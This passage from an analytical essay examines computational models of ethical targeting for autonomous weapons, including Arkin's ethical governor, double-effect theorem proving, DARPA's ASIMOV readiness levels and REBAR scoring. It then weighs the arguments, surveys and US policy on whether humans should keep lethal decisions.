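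When information is missing, the second step errs toward permitting the attack. A prohibition blocks the attack only if the governor has the facts that trigger it, so it does not protect a hospital that is missing from the map and the sensor data. The governor needs positive evidence that its target is an enemy, but not that the surroundings are empty. Arkin and colleagues assume that machines will eventually identify targets accurately despite the confusion of battle, which they acknowledge is a major assumption.

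The law does not specify the limit needed for the fourth step, so the designers had to supply one. Each target has a military necessity rating from 1 to 5, which determines how much collateral damage the governor permits.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

This is a coarse version of the exchange rate in a weighted sum. The designers describe the values as purely hypothetical, and someone would still have to decide where "low" ends and "medium" begins. For a target rated 5, no level of damage in the table is excessive.

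The governor starts with the most effective weapon. It tries every release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target, discards any that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected "carnage". This estimate includes both casualties and damage to buildings. If the carnage is still too high for the target's rating, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon.

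The design also allows a human operator to override the governor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion program, the responsibility advisor, for use before a mission, and discusses the consequences of overrides. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that an override would send military lawyers a message to review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. He didn't know whether the Defense Department intended to use the design.

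### The convoy

In one demonstration, a simulated drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. Its orders cover small enemy convoys inside marked zones. Targets there have a necessity rating of 2, so the governor permits only low collateral damage. The drone finds a convoy with a regional hospital nearby to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The researchers have set the control software to attack any enemy it identifies, so the software proposes to fire.

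The convoy is inside the zone and no prohibition covers it, so it passes the second step. The order to engage convoys satisfies the third. In the researchers' invented figures, the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of neutralising the convoy and a Hellfire has a 20 per cent chance, so the search starts with the bomb. The governor discards release positions from which the blast would damage the hospital, because a prohibition covers hospitals. It also discards those that would damage the apartment building, because that is too much harm for a target with this rating. It selects a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. That counts as low collateral damage, and the drone drops the bomb.

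The governor protects the hospital more than the apartment building. Suppose the convoy were rated 5 and every possible strike damaged one building or the other. The governor would still forbid a strike that damaged the hospital, but it would permit one that damaged the apartment building, however many people lived there.

The program's hospital rule is also broader than the main legal rule behind it, which forbids making a hospital the object of an attack and requires the parties to respect and protect it. The program excludes any bomb whose blast would reach the hospital, even if the target is something else. In another demonstration, the governor blocks an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. Both are cautious, defensible readings of the law, but another programmer could build a different governor from the same treaties.

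The governor searches the weapons in order and accepts the first that passes, so in this case it never evaluates the Hellfires. In the invented figures, they endanger civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. If each missile had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, firing all four would succeed 59 per cent of the time. A commander might reasonably decide that this isn't good enough, but the governor never makes the comparison between weapons that *Additional Protocol I* requires.

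The demonstrations show that the program follows its rules in simulation. They don't include military lawyers' verdicts on the same scenes, so they can't show whether those rules lead to the decisions a good lawyer would make.

### Double effect as a set of proofs

The governor limits how much harm a strike may do. The doctrine of double effect, an old ethical principle, also limits how the harm may come about. It permits some actions with both good and bad effects, but only if the harm is a side effect rather than the aim or the method. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned this principle into conditions that a theorem prover (a program that searches for logical proofs) can check. They used a logic with symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do.

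To see how the conditions work, suppose that the convoy is heading to a village where it will kill ten civilians. Bombing the convoy will save them but kill two civilians in the taxi. In a different strike, the drone bombs the taxi so that the wreck blocks the road and the convoy turns back. This strike also saves ten civilians and kills two.

| Condition | Bomb the convoy | Bomb the taxi |
|---|---|---|
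| The action is not forbidden | Passes | Fails, because the taxi is civilian |
| The good outweighs the bad by more than a set amount | Passes (ten saved, two killed) | Passes (ten saved, two killed) |
| The agent intends a good effect | Passes | Passes |
| The agent intends no bad effect | Passes if the agent only wants to stop the convoy | Fails if destroying the taxi counts as a bad effect |
| The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | Passes, because the strike would work without the taxi there | Fails, because the wreck is what stops the convoy |
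| The agent would rather not have had to act | Not checked | Not checked |

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left the last condition out of the program because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances, which is hard to compute. To test whether harm is a means to the good effect, the program removes every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. They admit that this definition of a means is far from perfect, particularly when the same object is involved in both effects.

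For the second condition, the program calculates

Σ [ Σ μ(f, y) for effects f that the action starts − Σ μ(f, y) for effects f that it ends ] > γ

where μ(f, y) is the value of effect f at time y, the outer sum runs over every moment from the action up to a chosen horizon, and γ is the threshold. Read strictly, the formula seems to leave out deaths that the action prevents, since an action can't end a state that has not begun. But the researchers simulated each scenario with and without the action, which supplies the missing comparison.

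The doctrine requires the good to significantly outweigh the harm. In the simulations, each death has a value of −1 and γ is 0.5, so saving one more person than the action kills is enough. With those settings, bombing the convoy would pass even if the taxi were a bus with nine passengers. The doctrine therefore has the same gap as the legal rule, and the builder must fill it by choosing γ. The builder must also measure the military advantage in the same units as the civilian deaths, which is harder if the convoy is carrying fuel than if it is about to attack a village.

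Leaving the enemy soldiers out of the table was also a choice. If their deaths count as a bad effect, an agent ordered to kill them intends a bad effect, and the doctrine forbids the strike even when no civilians are at risk. To use the program in war, the builder has to give enemy deaths a value of at least zero.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their program on two trolley problems in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one, the trolley can be diverted to another track, where it would kill one person. In the other, it can be stopped by pushing one person in front of it. The program approved the diversion and rejected the push. The cases differed on only one condition, whether the harm was a means of saving the two people. The proofs took about a second in total. These tests show that the logic can reproduce two familiar answers, but nobody has used such tests to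 show that it gives good answers about air strikes. The researchers chose the doctrine partly because people's answers to such dilemmas tend to follow it, so this model also relies partly on survey answers.

The conditions on intention are the hardest to apply. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a human. If one car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, the doctrine forbids its manoeuvre but permits the same one by the other car. They conclude that nobody can verify a system whose intentions are hidden, and that asking the system would mean relying on its honesty. Their program also treats an agent as free of bad intentions unless it can prove otherwise.

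A test of permissibility probably does not need these conditions. The legal rule of proportionality does not depend on motive, and a commander who is secretly pleased about the taxi has ordered the same strike as one who regrets it. Their attitudes arguably affect how much they are to blame rather than whether the strike is permissible.

*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) presents a later version that is closer to the law in one respect, because its first two conditions depend on what the agent believes when it acts, not on the facts as they turn out. This version also permits harm as a means if the agent knows that the harm will fall only on itself, which would allow a soldier to dive on a grenade. But the core requirements for the logic still do not include uncertainty, so a commander who thinks there is a one in ten chance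 that families are sheltering in the basement cannot enter that estimate.

### What no program can decide

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that no procedure can determine, for every statement in a logic as rich as theirs, whether a proof exists. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler base an argument against lethal autonomous weapons on a closely related result in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014).

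Their argument uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. No program can solve it in every case. Suppose that program A could. Someone could then write a program B that takes any program's code, uses A to predict whether that program stops when run on its own code, and does the opposite. When B is run on its own code, it runs for ever if A predicts that it will stop, and stops if A predicts that it will run for ever. A's prediction is wrong in both cases, so A cannot exist.

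Englert and colleagues apply this to a railway. An engineer whom the authorities distrust has written the software for a switch and hands over all her code. A robot must keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a train towards a group of workers, and release her otherwise. The code determines a single right answer, but no program can always find it, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. This holds even if the software always finishes quickly, because the number of possible inputs is infinite.

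In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles and caused crashes that killed hundreds. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles and inspect their code. A drone must use deadly force if the code is malicious, and must not if it isn't.

The mathematics is correct, and it shows that no machine could be programmed to act rightly in every conceivable case, but it is a weak objection to a model like the ethical governor. The governor checks a finite list of conditions against a finite set of facts and then searches a limited set of weapons and positions, so it can always finish. The inspection drone has to predict what another program would do on every possible input, which a commander usually doesn't need to know before a strike.

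The drone could also follow a cautious rule and fire only when it has proved that the code is malicious. It would fail to fire on some malicious convoys, but failing to reach an answer would never lead it to kill. Englert and colleagues count both kinds of mistake as failures to act morally, so their theorem still applies to the cautious rule. But the rule would fit the legal presumption that a doubtful target is civilian.

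They concede that such cases may be rare and artificial. They also do not say whether a human inspector would do better, so the theorem is no reason to prefer a person's judgement to a machine's.

It matters more for certifying the weapon itself. No universal checker could take the code of any weapon and determine whether it would ever break a given rule. A manufacturer can still prove things about one particular program, and Englert and colleagues recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. That seems sensible, but the proof would not show that the specification itself was adequate. A governor could meet its specification while its table permitted far too many civilian deaths.

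Englert and colleagues would prefer that nobody develop such weapons, partly because a government might use the theorem to excuse an unlawful killing as a provably unavoidable exception. This fear is reasonable, but it concerns how governments behave and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying to test autonomous weapons against ethical standards by scoring their behaviour in simulations. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), describes two 12-month phases. The programme, which does not build weapons, pays contractors to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to operate in it.

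DARPA wants "autonomy readiness levels" modelled on technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s for how mature a technology is. The new levels would be based on the US Defense Department's five principles for AI, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA also states in the call that it aims to understand how weapons reason about difficult engagements, rather than how well their algorithms detect objects.

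DARPA (2024) announced contracts that December with seven organisations, including Kitware, Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the New South Wales project, said in ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) that international discussion of these weapons had stayed very general. His team wants to evaluate particular systems.

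DARPA set two numerical targets for the contractors' scales. Coverage is the share of scenarios that a scale can score, and its target rises from 80 per cent in the first phase to 95 per cent in the second. Repeatability is the share of slightly varied scenarios that get the same level, and its target rises from 68 to 95 per cent. Both are worth having, but repeatability doesn't show that the levels are correct, since a scale that gave every scenario level 3 would be perfectly repeatable. DARPA refers to the "correct" level but doesn't explain who decides it. The nearest thing to a human check is an advisory group on ethical, legal and social questions, which is supposed to review the scenes and the weapons' performance from a human point of view.

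In January 2026, the programme's web page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, still described the work as under way and gave no results or end date. Two full phases starting from the December 2024 announcement would last until about the end of 2026. The contractors' papers give the details of how such a scale might work.

### Readiness levels

Arkin works with Lockheed Martin on one of the DARPA-funded projects. The team's scheme gives a weapon a score for each of the five principles, made up of a number for legal compliance and, where earned, a letter for conduct beyond what the law requires. For "responsible", 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means it just meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum.

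The letters cover these abilities:

- A is for double intention, the principle that an attacker should actively try to reduce civilian casualties and accept some cost to do so, beyond merely not intending them.
- B is for honour, which might mean abandoning an attack that is legal but dishonourable.
- C is for assurance that the war itself is just.
- D is for helping with hard choices, such as what to do about child soldiers who are openly hostile and whom the law allows soldiers to shoot.

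Arkin and colleagues reuse the convoy to illustrate their method but don't score it. Under their scheme, a strike that broke the law would presumably get 0, and no letter could make up for that. A strike that met the legal minimum but risked the taxi might get 1, and a drone that waited for the taxi to leave, at some risk of losing the convoy, might get 1A. The number measures whether an action is permissible, and the letter measures how admirable it is. Keeping them separate is a good idea because a weighted sum would let one compensate for the other.

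The numbers above 1 are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't define what it would mean for a weapon to be 20 per cent better than lawful. The boundary between 0 and 1 also depends on a lawyer's judgement, so a person takes the most important step in a model built from law. The law's meaning can also easily change when it is turned into a program. For example, the paper describes proportionality as avoiding more force than the objective requires, which leaves civilian harm out of the comparison.

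To produce the levels, the team breaks the claim that a weapon acts ethically into smaller claims until it reaches ones that simulation data can support. The score combines the difficulty of the scenario, the weapon's specified capabilities and its behaviour in simulated missions. The paper describes the structure as still under development and reports no scores.

### REBAR

Diller and colleagues have gone further and scored a drone. Kitware, one of the seven contractors, took part in their work, which DARPA also funded. They divide the same five principles into 43 key attributes, such as detecting objects or holding back near bystanders. They then divide the attributes into 121 behaviours, and the behaviours into 135 observables, which a computer can read from the simulation's records, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle.

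Each observable has a difficulty score between 0 and 100, which depends on the conditions of the simulated mission. In the paper's example, detecting vehicles, a table gives ratings for four conditions: hours from solar noon, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. The lowest rating becomes the difficulty of the whole test. If a drone flies at 3,000 metres, five hours from solar noon, with a fog level of 2 and a rain level of 1, the difficulty is 20, which is the rating for light rain and the lowest of the four.

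The researchers chose this minimum rule because they think passing a test should certify a drone only up to the easiest of the test's conditions. But the rule ignores all the other conditions. Dry weather is rated 10, so a dry flight through the thickest fog at 6,000 metres, eight hours from noon, would score 10, the same as a clear noon flight at 500 metres.

If the drone passes a test, it earns the test's difficulty score, plus or minus a few points of partial credit on some tests. If it fails, it gets no score for that test rather than a zero. The score for a behaviour or attribute is the lowest score among the parts below it that have one. A separate "confidence" figure records the share of tests passed.

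In the paper's example, one attribute depends on three tests, with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. The first two tests belong to one behaviour and the third to another. In the first run the drone passes all three, so the behaviours score 30 and 50, and the attribute scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. In the second run it fails the easiest test. The first behaviour now scores 80, because only its harder test has a score, and the attribute score rises to 50 while confidence falls to 67 per cent. Averaged over both runs, the attribute scores 40 with 83 per cent confidence.

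The last row of this table extends the example by the same rules.

| Tests the drone passes | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three (30, 80 and 50) | 30 | 100% |
| Two (80 and 50) | 50 | 67% |
| One (80) | 80 | 33% |

The drone gets its highest score by failing every test except the hardest. If the test with a difficulty of 30 were "do not mark a target next to civilians", marking one would raise the drone's score. Diller and colleagues keep the two figures separate so that readers can see successes and failures independently. This prevents anyone who reads both from being misled, but not a buyer who ranks drones by score alone. Counting each failure as zero would fix this, although a single failed test would then ruin the score for the whole attribute. That may be the right result for tests that involve sparing civilians.

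The paper also calculates confidence inconsistently. Its written definition counts the parts immediately below an attribute that have a score. Both behaviours have a score in the second run, so confidence would be 100 per cent and the failure would disappear. The worked example counts the underlying tests instead, which makes more sense and is presumably what the researchers intended.

Diller and colleagues then tested a simple drone that searches for targets, such as a mobile radar, and reports them. They generated 215 versions of the mission by varying the drone's approach, how well the objects were concealed, and how many civilians were present and how close they were. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies, detecting objects and completing its mission. But its confidence figure for not marking targets near civilians was low even in the easy versions, and the researchers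 concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

This result is useful because it separates recognising a civilian from acting on that information, but it isn't very surprising. The paper's conditions for engaging a target concern the drone's confidence in what it has detected, and none mentions bystanders. The drone apparently never had a rule about bystanders, and the benchmark detected that gap. This is some evidence that the method works, but a drone with such a rule would be a better test.

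Rain, fog and altitude measure how hard it is to see. Visibility matters morally, since a drone that mistakes a family car for an army truck may kill the family, but it isn't the same as moral difficulty. Attacking an isolated tank in thick fog may be hard for the sensors but easy to justify, while a sniper on the roof of a full school is a very hard case even in clear weather. The experiments come closer to measuring moral difficulty when they vary the number and proximity of civilians. However, the listed variables do not include military advantage, so the experiments can't show whether the difficulty score follows the balance that proportionality requires. The vehicle example also measures the kind of detection performance that DARPA's call set aside.

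Diller and colleagues report no human ratings of difficulty, so there is no evidence yet that their scale matches what officers or lawyers find hard. To test this, they could ask military lawyers and officers to judge whether attacking the target is permissible in a sample of the 215 existing scenario versions, and to rate how difficult each decision was. If the ratings and disagreements bore no relation to the difficulty scores, the scale would be measuring something else, such as how hard it is for a drone to interpret the scene.

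## The case for keeping the decision with people

Researchers could repair most of the faults described so far by writing the missing rule about bystanders, counting failed tests as zero, or calibrating their weights on thousands of cases instead of six. Some writers think a person should still decide whether to use lethal force, even with these repairs.

The question is already practical. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that about two years earlier a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, probably the first such deaths. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog cites an earlier reported attack, on retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (December 2026) argues for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

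The arguments fall into two groups, depending on whether they would still hold if a model's verdict on every strike matched that of a careful and well-informed commander. Those that would still hold are about who ought to decide, and the rest are about how good the models are.

### Context

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) argues that close ground combat requires judgement that computers lack. A child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers work out which from the child's behaviour and surroundings, whereas a computer compares its inputs with patterns it has learned.

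The argument has three premises. Whether a strike is permissible can depend on facts that nobody could list in advance. A model responds only to the features its builders chose or the patterns in its data. A person can notice the other facts and weigh them properly.

The limitations of the earlier models support the first two premises. Arkin's governor could not protect a hospital that was missing from its map and sensor data, and the REV model had no principle for the risk of nuclear escalation. Reed and Jones concede that the Metric of Evil ignores motives and political circumstances because they are hard to quantify, and suggest that users may have to weigh the context themselves.

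The third premise is weaker. A commander who approves an air strike is usually far from the target and depends on reports and video, which a model could also receive. General Richardson had no feel for the building in Mosul from which he could have learned about the people inside. Ramos also limits the claim, accepting that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse the sensors.

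This argument would fail if the model were perfect, because its verdict would match the commander's whatever the commander noticed. But it is hard to prove that a model is perfect. Testers can compare verdicts only on cases they have thought of, and the argument is about unforeseen cases.

### Responsibility

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, starts from the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that people who use violence to prevent a greater evil are still responsible for the wrong that remains. Filler concludes that this responsibility must stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, calls for more than legal compliance. Schwarz describes responsibility as a relation between people, in which someone answers to everyone affected by the force and regards them as humans, not data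 points.

On this view, a person can answer for a death only if they understood the decision well enough to give the reasons that were supposed to justify it. An officer who approved a strike because the screen showed a low score can report the score, but that does not answer a relative who asks why the deaths were acceptable.

This argument holds even if the model is always right, because a correct verdict doesn't by itself give anyone reasons. But it counts more against unexplained verdicts than against models. A commander who reads the rule a program applied, checks it against the facts and agrees with it can answer for the result. A commander would find it much harder to answer for a verdict from the calibrated Metric of Evil, which gives wounds zero weight, because nobody could explain that weight to a wounded civilian.

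Commanders also answer for subordinates whose reasoning they did not share. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law who also advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics greatly overstate the gap in accountability. He argues that soldiers and autonomous weapons do not differ significantly with respect to criminal responsibility. His reply is about who can be convicted, but Schwarz is asking for something that a conviction might not provide.

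Responsibility can also be a reason to use a machine. Filler points out that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm may have dirty hands as well.

### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, held that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". In the passage Heller quotes, he wanted a human to decide afresh in each case. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, also quoted by Heller, considers autonomous weapons evil in themselves because they violate the respect owed to enemies' humanity. A contributor to the ICRC's blog objects that such a weapon treats a person as "a thing to be processed rather than someone to be reckoned with".

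The argument's premises are that whoever decides to kill someone, even an enemy soldier, owes them recognition as a person, and that a machine cannot give it. Suppose the two snipers in Mosul had been alone in the building. On this view, an officer who ordered the strike would have wronged neither of them, but a machine that chose the same strike for the same military reasons would have wronged both. The perfect model does not answer this argument, because the objection is to a machine making the decision, even when the decision is correct.

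One difficulty is that a lot of human killing fails the same standard. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider its victims as individuals. The people who planned the strike in Mosul did not know civilians were there, so nobody considered them. Heller accuses critics of a romanticised view of war in which most killing happens face to face. A defender of the standard could condemn artillery too, which would rule out a large part of modern warfare. Or they could require only that someone recognise that people in the area would die, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon there can meet that requirement.

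The other difficulty is that if a machine killed fewer civilians than officers do, keeping the decision with officers would mean more civilian deaths. Someone who would accept no extra deaths can still say that machine killing is a wrong, but not that the wrong justifies a ban whatever the machine's record. Someone who would accept many extra deaths has to defend that position to the families of those killed. Being killed by a machine's decision plausibly adds something to the wrong, but it is much less plausible that it adds enough to outweigh a substantial number of lives.

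A related worry is scale. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that there are moral limits on how far people should systematise violence, and notes that systematic violence was a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Agreement between people and a model on single strikes can't remove this problem, because the model could be right about each strike and still make it easy to carry out far more of them.

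### The advisory tool

Reed and Jones take a more moderate position. They defend the Metric of Evil as an adviser, but doubt that a program can give ethical judgements that are reliable, objective and unqualified. They base this doubt on a dilemma they call McLaren's Tradeoff, after the computer scientist Bruce McLaren. To give ethical judgements, a tool must oversimplify its inputs so that the problem is computable; otherwise, it can only point out what is ethically relevant.

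McLaren's own programs, Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, do not give judgements. A user describes a case in a coded form, the program returns the considerations that bear on it, and the user decides. The Metric of Evil does give a judgement, and Reed and Jones find that it oversimplifies the choice of which harms to list, the sorting of events into categories, and the weights. For instance, a user must enter a treaty violation as "major" or "minor", although the model does not clearly define the difference.

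Reed and Jones then apply the dilemma to MedEthEx, a medical program by Susan and Michael Anderson that outputs whether an action is permissible and the principle behind that answer. From cases on which experts agreed, MedEthEx derived the rule that a doctor should challenge a patient's decision only if it is less than fully autonomous and involves either some violation of the duty not to harm or a severe violation of the duty to benefit the patient. This is more informative than a score, but a person still has to determine whether the decision was fully autonomous, and Reed and Jones note that some cultures emphasise the individual's independence and others the family's role. As with the REV model, people still make the hard part of the judgement when they supply the input.

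The dilemma is real but less severe than it sounds. Every judgement leaves something out, including a commander's. A simplification is excessive only if the missing detail would have changed the verdict, and researchers can test whether it would. Reed and Jones themselves know of no conclusive reason why the metric couldn't improve, and they remark that the doubt matters less if the test is whether the metric outperforms human judges. A language model weakens the dilemma further because the user can describe a case in ordinary prose without coding it. However, the user cannot inspect how the model weighs each detail, whereas the metric's weights, though odd, were printed in a table.

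The metric would be useful as advice mainly when its result went against the plan. That could prompt analysts to reconsider, or to look at a harm they had overlooked. The paper raises the concern that, because the metric gives no explanation, sceptical users may ignore it, while credulous users may obey it and have no way to spot an exception.

The metric is also open to deliberate misuse. In the Army proposal that preceded it, analysts had to label each harm as necessary, consequential, selfish or malicious. An analyst who favoured an attack could call its harms necessary and cite the program's output to support the attack. The later version replaced these labels with categories of intention and foresight, which make such mislabelling harder but not impossible. Reed and Jones warn that blind use could "justify completely immoral actions".

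The Alabama team holds designers responsible for making the metric's limits clear and building displays that discourage misreading, and users responsible for tempering the output with their own ethical judgement. The team built the metric into prototype software but declined to call it suitable for practical use. Gregory Reed had also worked on a program that helped nurse managers run hospital units, and the experience was discouraging because users tended to read a green or red display as a certain conclusion. The paper quotes a 1987 warning that a person who only watches a meter and pushes a button when the needle turns red has a "merely symbolic" part in the decision. The team says it has no well-tested remedy.

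This position depends on the models' faults, and Reed and Jones's main reasons for keeping a person in charge would largely disappear if the model were perfect. They observe that an autonomous robot would comply automatically, so the lack of an explanation would be no obstacle and reliability would matter more.

They also endorse the Andersons' advice that machines should probably not act where ethicists disagree about the right course. The experts in the REV study disagreed more often than they agreed, so this rule would leave all such dilemmas to people, but it would not give people a better basis for their answers.

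### The soldier who does not exist

Heller's main reply is that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably turns thought into action. Real soldiers have cognitive and social biases, physical limits and strong emotions, and danger makes all of them worse. Heller therefore considers it only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have.

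Critics value compassion because a soldier may spare someone whom the rules would allow him to kill. Heller answers that the law of war does not depend on compassion, that stress and anger do far more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion sometimes leads to bad outcomes.

This is a strong reply to the argument from context, whose third premise is that people have abilities they may in fact lack under fire. But if people are poor judges, that only lowers the standard a machine has to meet, and a particular machine may still fall short. The drone in the REBAR tests did, marking targets near civilians even in easy conditions. The reply also has little force against the argument from dignity, which requires that a person decide but not that the person be especially good at it.

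Heller answers the dignity objection by arguing that an autonomous weapon decides nothing. It carries out targeting rules that humans gave it, so when it kills, the humans who chose those rules have decided to kill. This argument works fairly well for distinction, since people can settle in advance that a weapon may attack tanks. It works less well for proportionality, because whoever approved tanks as targets has not judged whether destroying a particular tank beside a bus would cause excessive harm. If nobody makes that judgement later, the machine's calculation replaces it, even if Heller is right that the calculation is not a decision.

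Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, argue that critics of autonomous weapons do not need to assume an ideal soldier. In their view, the law of war was designed around human abilities and limits, and critics may reasonably doubt that autonomous weapons fit it. They describe the argument as one about "compatibility between flawed humans and flawed law". The correction is fair, but it supports rewriting the rules for machines as much as it supports excluding machines.

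Ramos offers a different answer, drawn from experience as the flawed soldier in the essay. In August 2009 the platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

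Ramos accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. Ramos therefore agrees with Heller's point about human error but rejects Heller's conclusion, and proposes giving the person better information while leaving the decision with them.

The story is good evidence for decision support, and it shows what taking responsibility looks like. It is poor evidence that human judgement catches what machines miss, because in this case the judgement failed. Every input favoured firing, and a machine with only those inputs might well have fired too. Heller's argument depends on whether people or machines would make fewer mistakes over a hundred firefights, which one incident can't show.

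Heller concedes one objection to autonomous weapons, that democratic states may find it easier to go to war if machines replace soldiers and fewer soldiers die. He calls this the most persuasive case against the weapons, and adds that lower civilian casualties would have the same effect. But he regards it as an objection to modern warfare in general, since most weapons of the past century have also made war easier in this way. The objection would hold even if a model perfectly judged when lethal force is permissible, and it would grow stronger as models improved, because fewer civilians would die.

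### Whether people judge machines differently

If people held machines to different moral norms than humans, their verdicts about human officers would be the wrong standard for a model that replaces those officers. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz tested whether people do this in *AI in the Sky* (2019), a set of three surveys about one air strike. The agent could launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Depending on the version, the agent was a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI.

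For each of the three agents, more than 80 per cent of the participants whose answers counted said that the agent should launch. Participants were asked what the agent should do, which is closer to a preference between options than to a judgement of permissibility. Blame was less uniform, as the decision to launch or cancel had a different effect on blame for the pilot than on blame for the machines. The researchers suggest that people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure such as a chain of command, so it lacks a justification that a pilot has. A model calibrated on blame would therefore need separate data for people and machines, while one calibrated on judgements of what the agent should do might not.

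But only 72 per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and only 51 per cent about the drone. The finding of equal norms applies to those who were comfortable. The others may include the people most likely to think that a machine should not decide, so the surveys probably understate the difference in norms.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a larger survey that dealt directly with the machine's role. In January 2026, 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland, rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

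That last use had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. In the other eight countries, the average response was neutral or mildly accepting. A minority may reject such weapons absolutely, but these averages do not suggest that most people share the strict form of Heyns's view.

Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition, meaning agreement with statements such as the claim that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It barely predicted support for the six uses taken together. Standardised to a common scale, its coefficient was −0.02, compared with 0.63 for the belief that AI benefits society. For the fully autonomous system alone, the coefficients were −0.17 and 0.74. So the moral objection affects opinion mostly where a machine kills without supervision,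 and even there the belief that AI benefits society affects it more.

The survey question described a defensive autonomous system, and the researchers expect that an offensive one would draw more principled opposition. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of such weapons, and respondents did not judge a particular strike. Taken with the earlier surveys, it suggests that many people would want a machine to reach the same verdict as a person but would still prefer the person to decide.

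### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. According to the department's summary, designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapons must also have performed adequately under realistic conditions.

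US Department of Defense policy sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban them or require a person to approve each attack. The 2023 update, which an official quoted by the department called "a clarification, not a major change", specifies which autonomous weapons need an additional senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding. The policy is closer to Heller's preferred standard, "meaningful human certification", than to Heyns's demand for a fresh human decision every time.

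According to the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, the directive also binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover law enforcement or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* reported in June 2026 that the president had directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The following month, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though its approval did not make them law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still described the requirement for appropriate human judgement as US policy.

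## Whether people agree enough to set a standard

Under US policy, commanders should be able to apply appropriate human judgement, but that judgement protects civilians only if it is reliable. If two equally qualified commanders would give opposite verdicts on the same strike, the safety of the people nearby depends on which commander is on duty.

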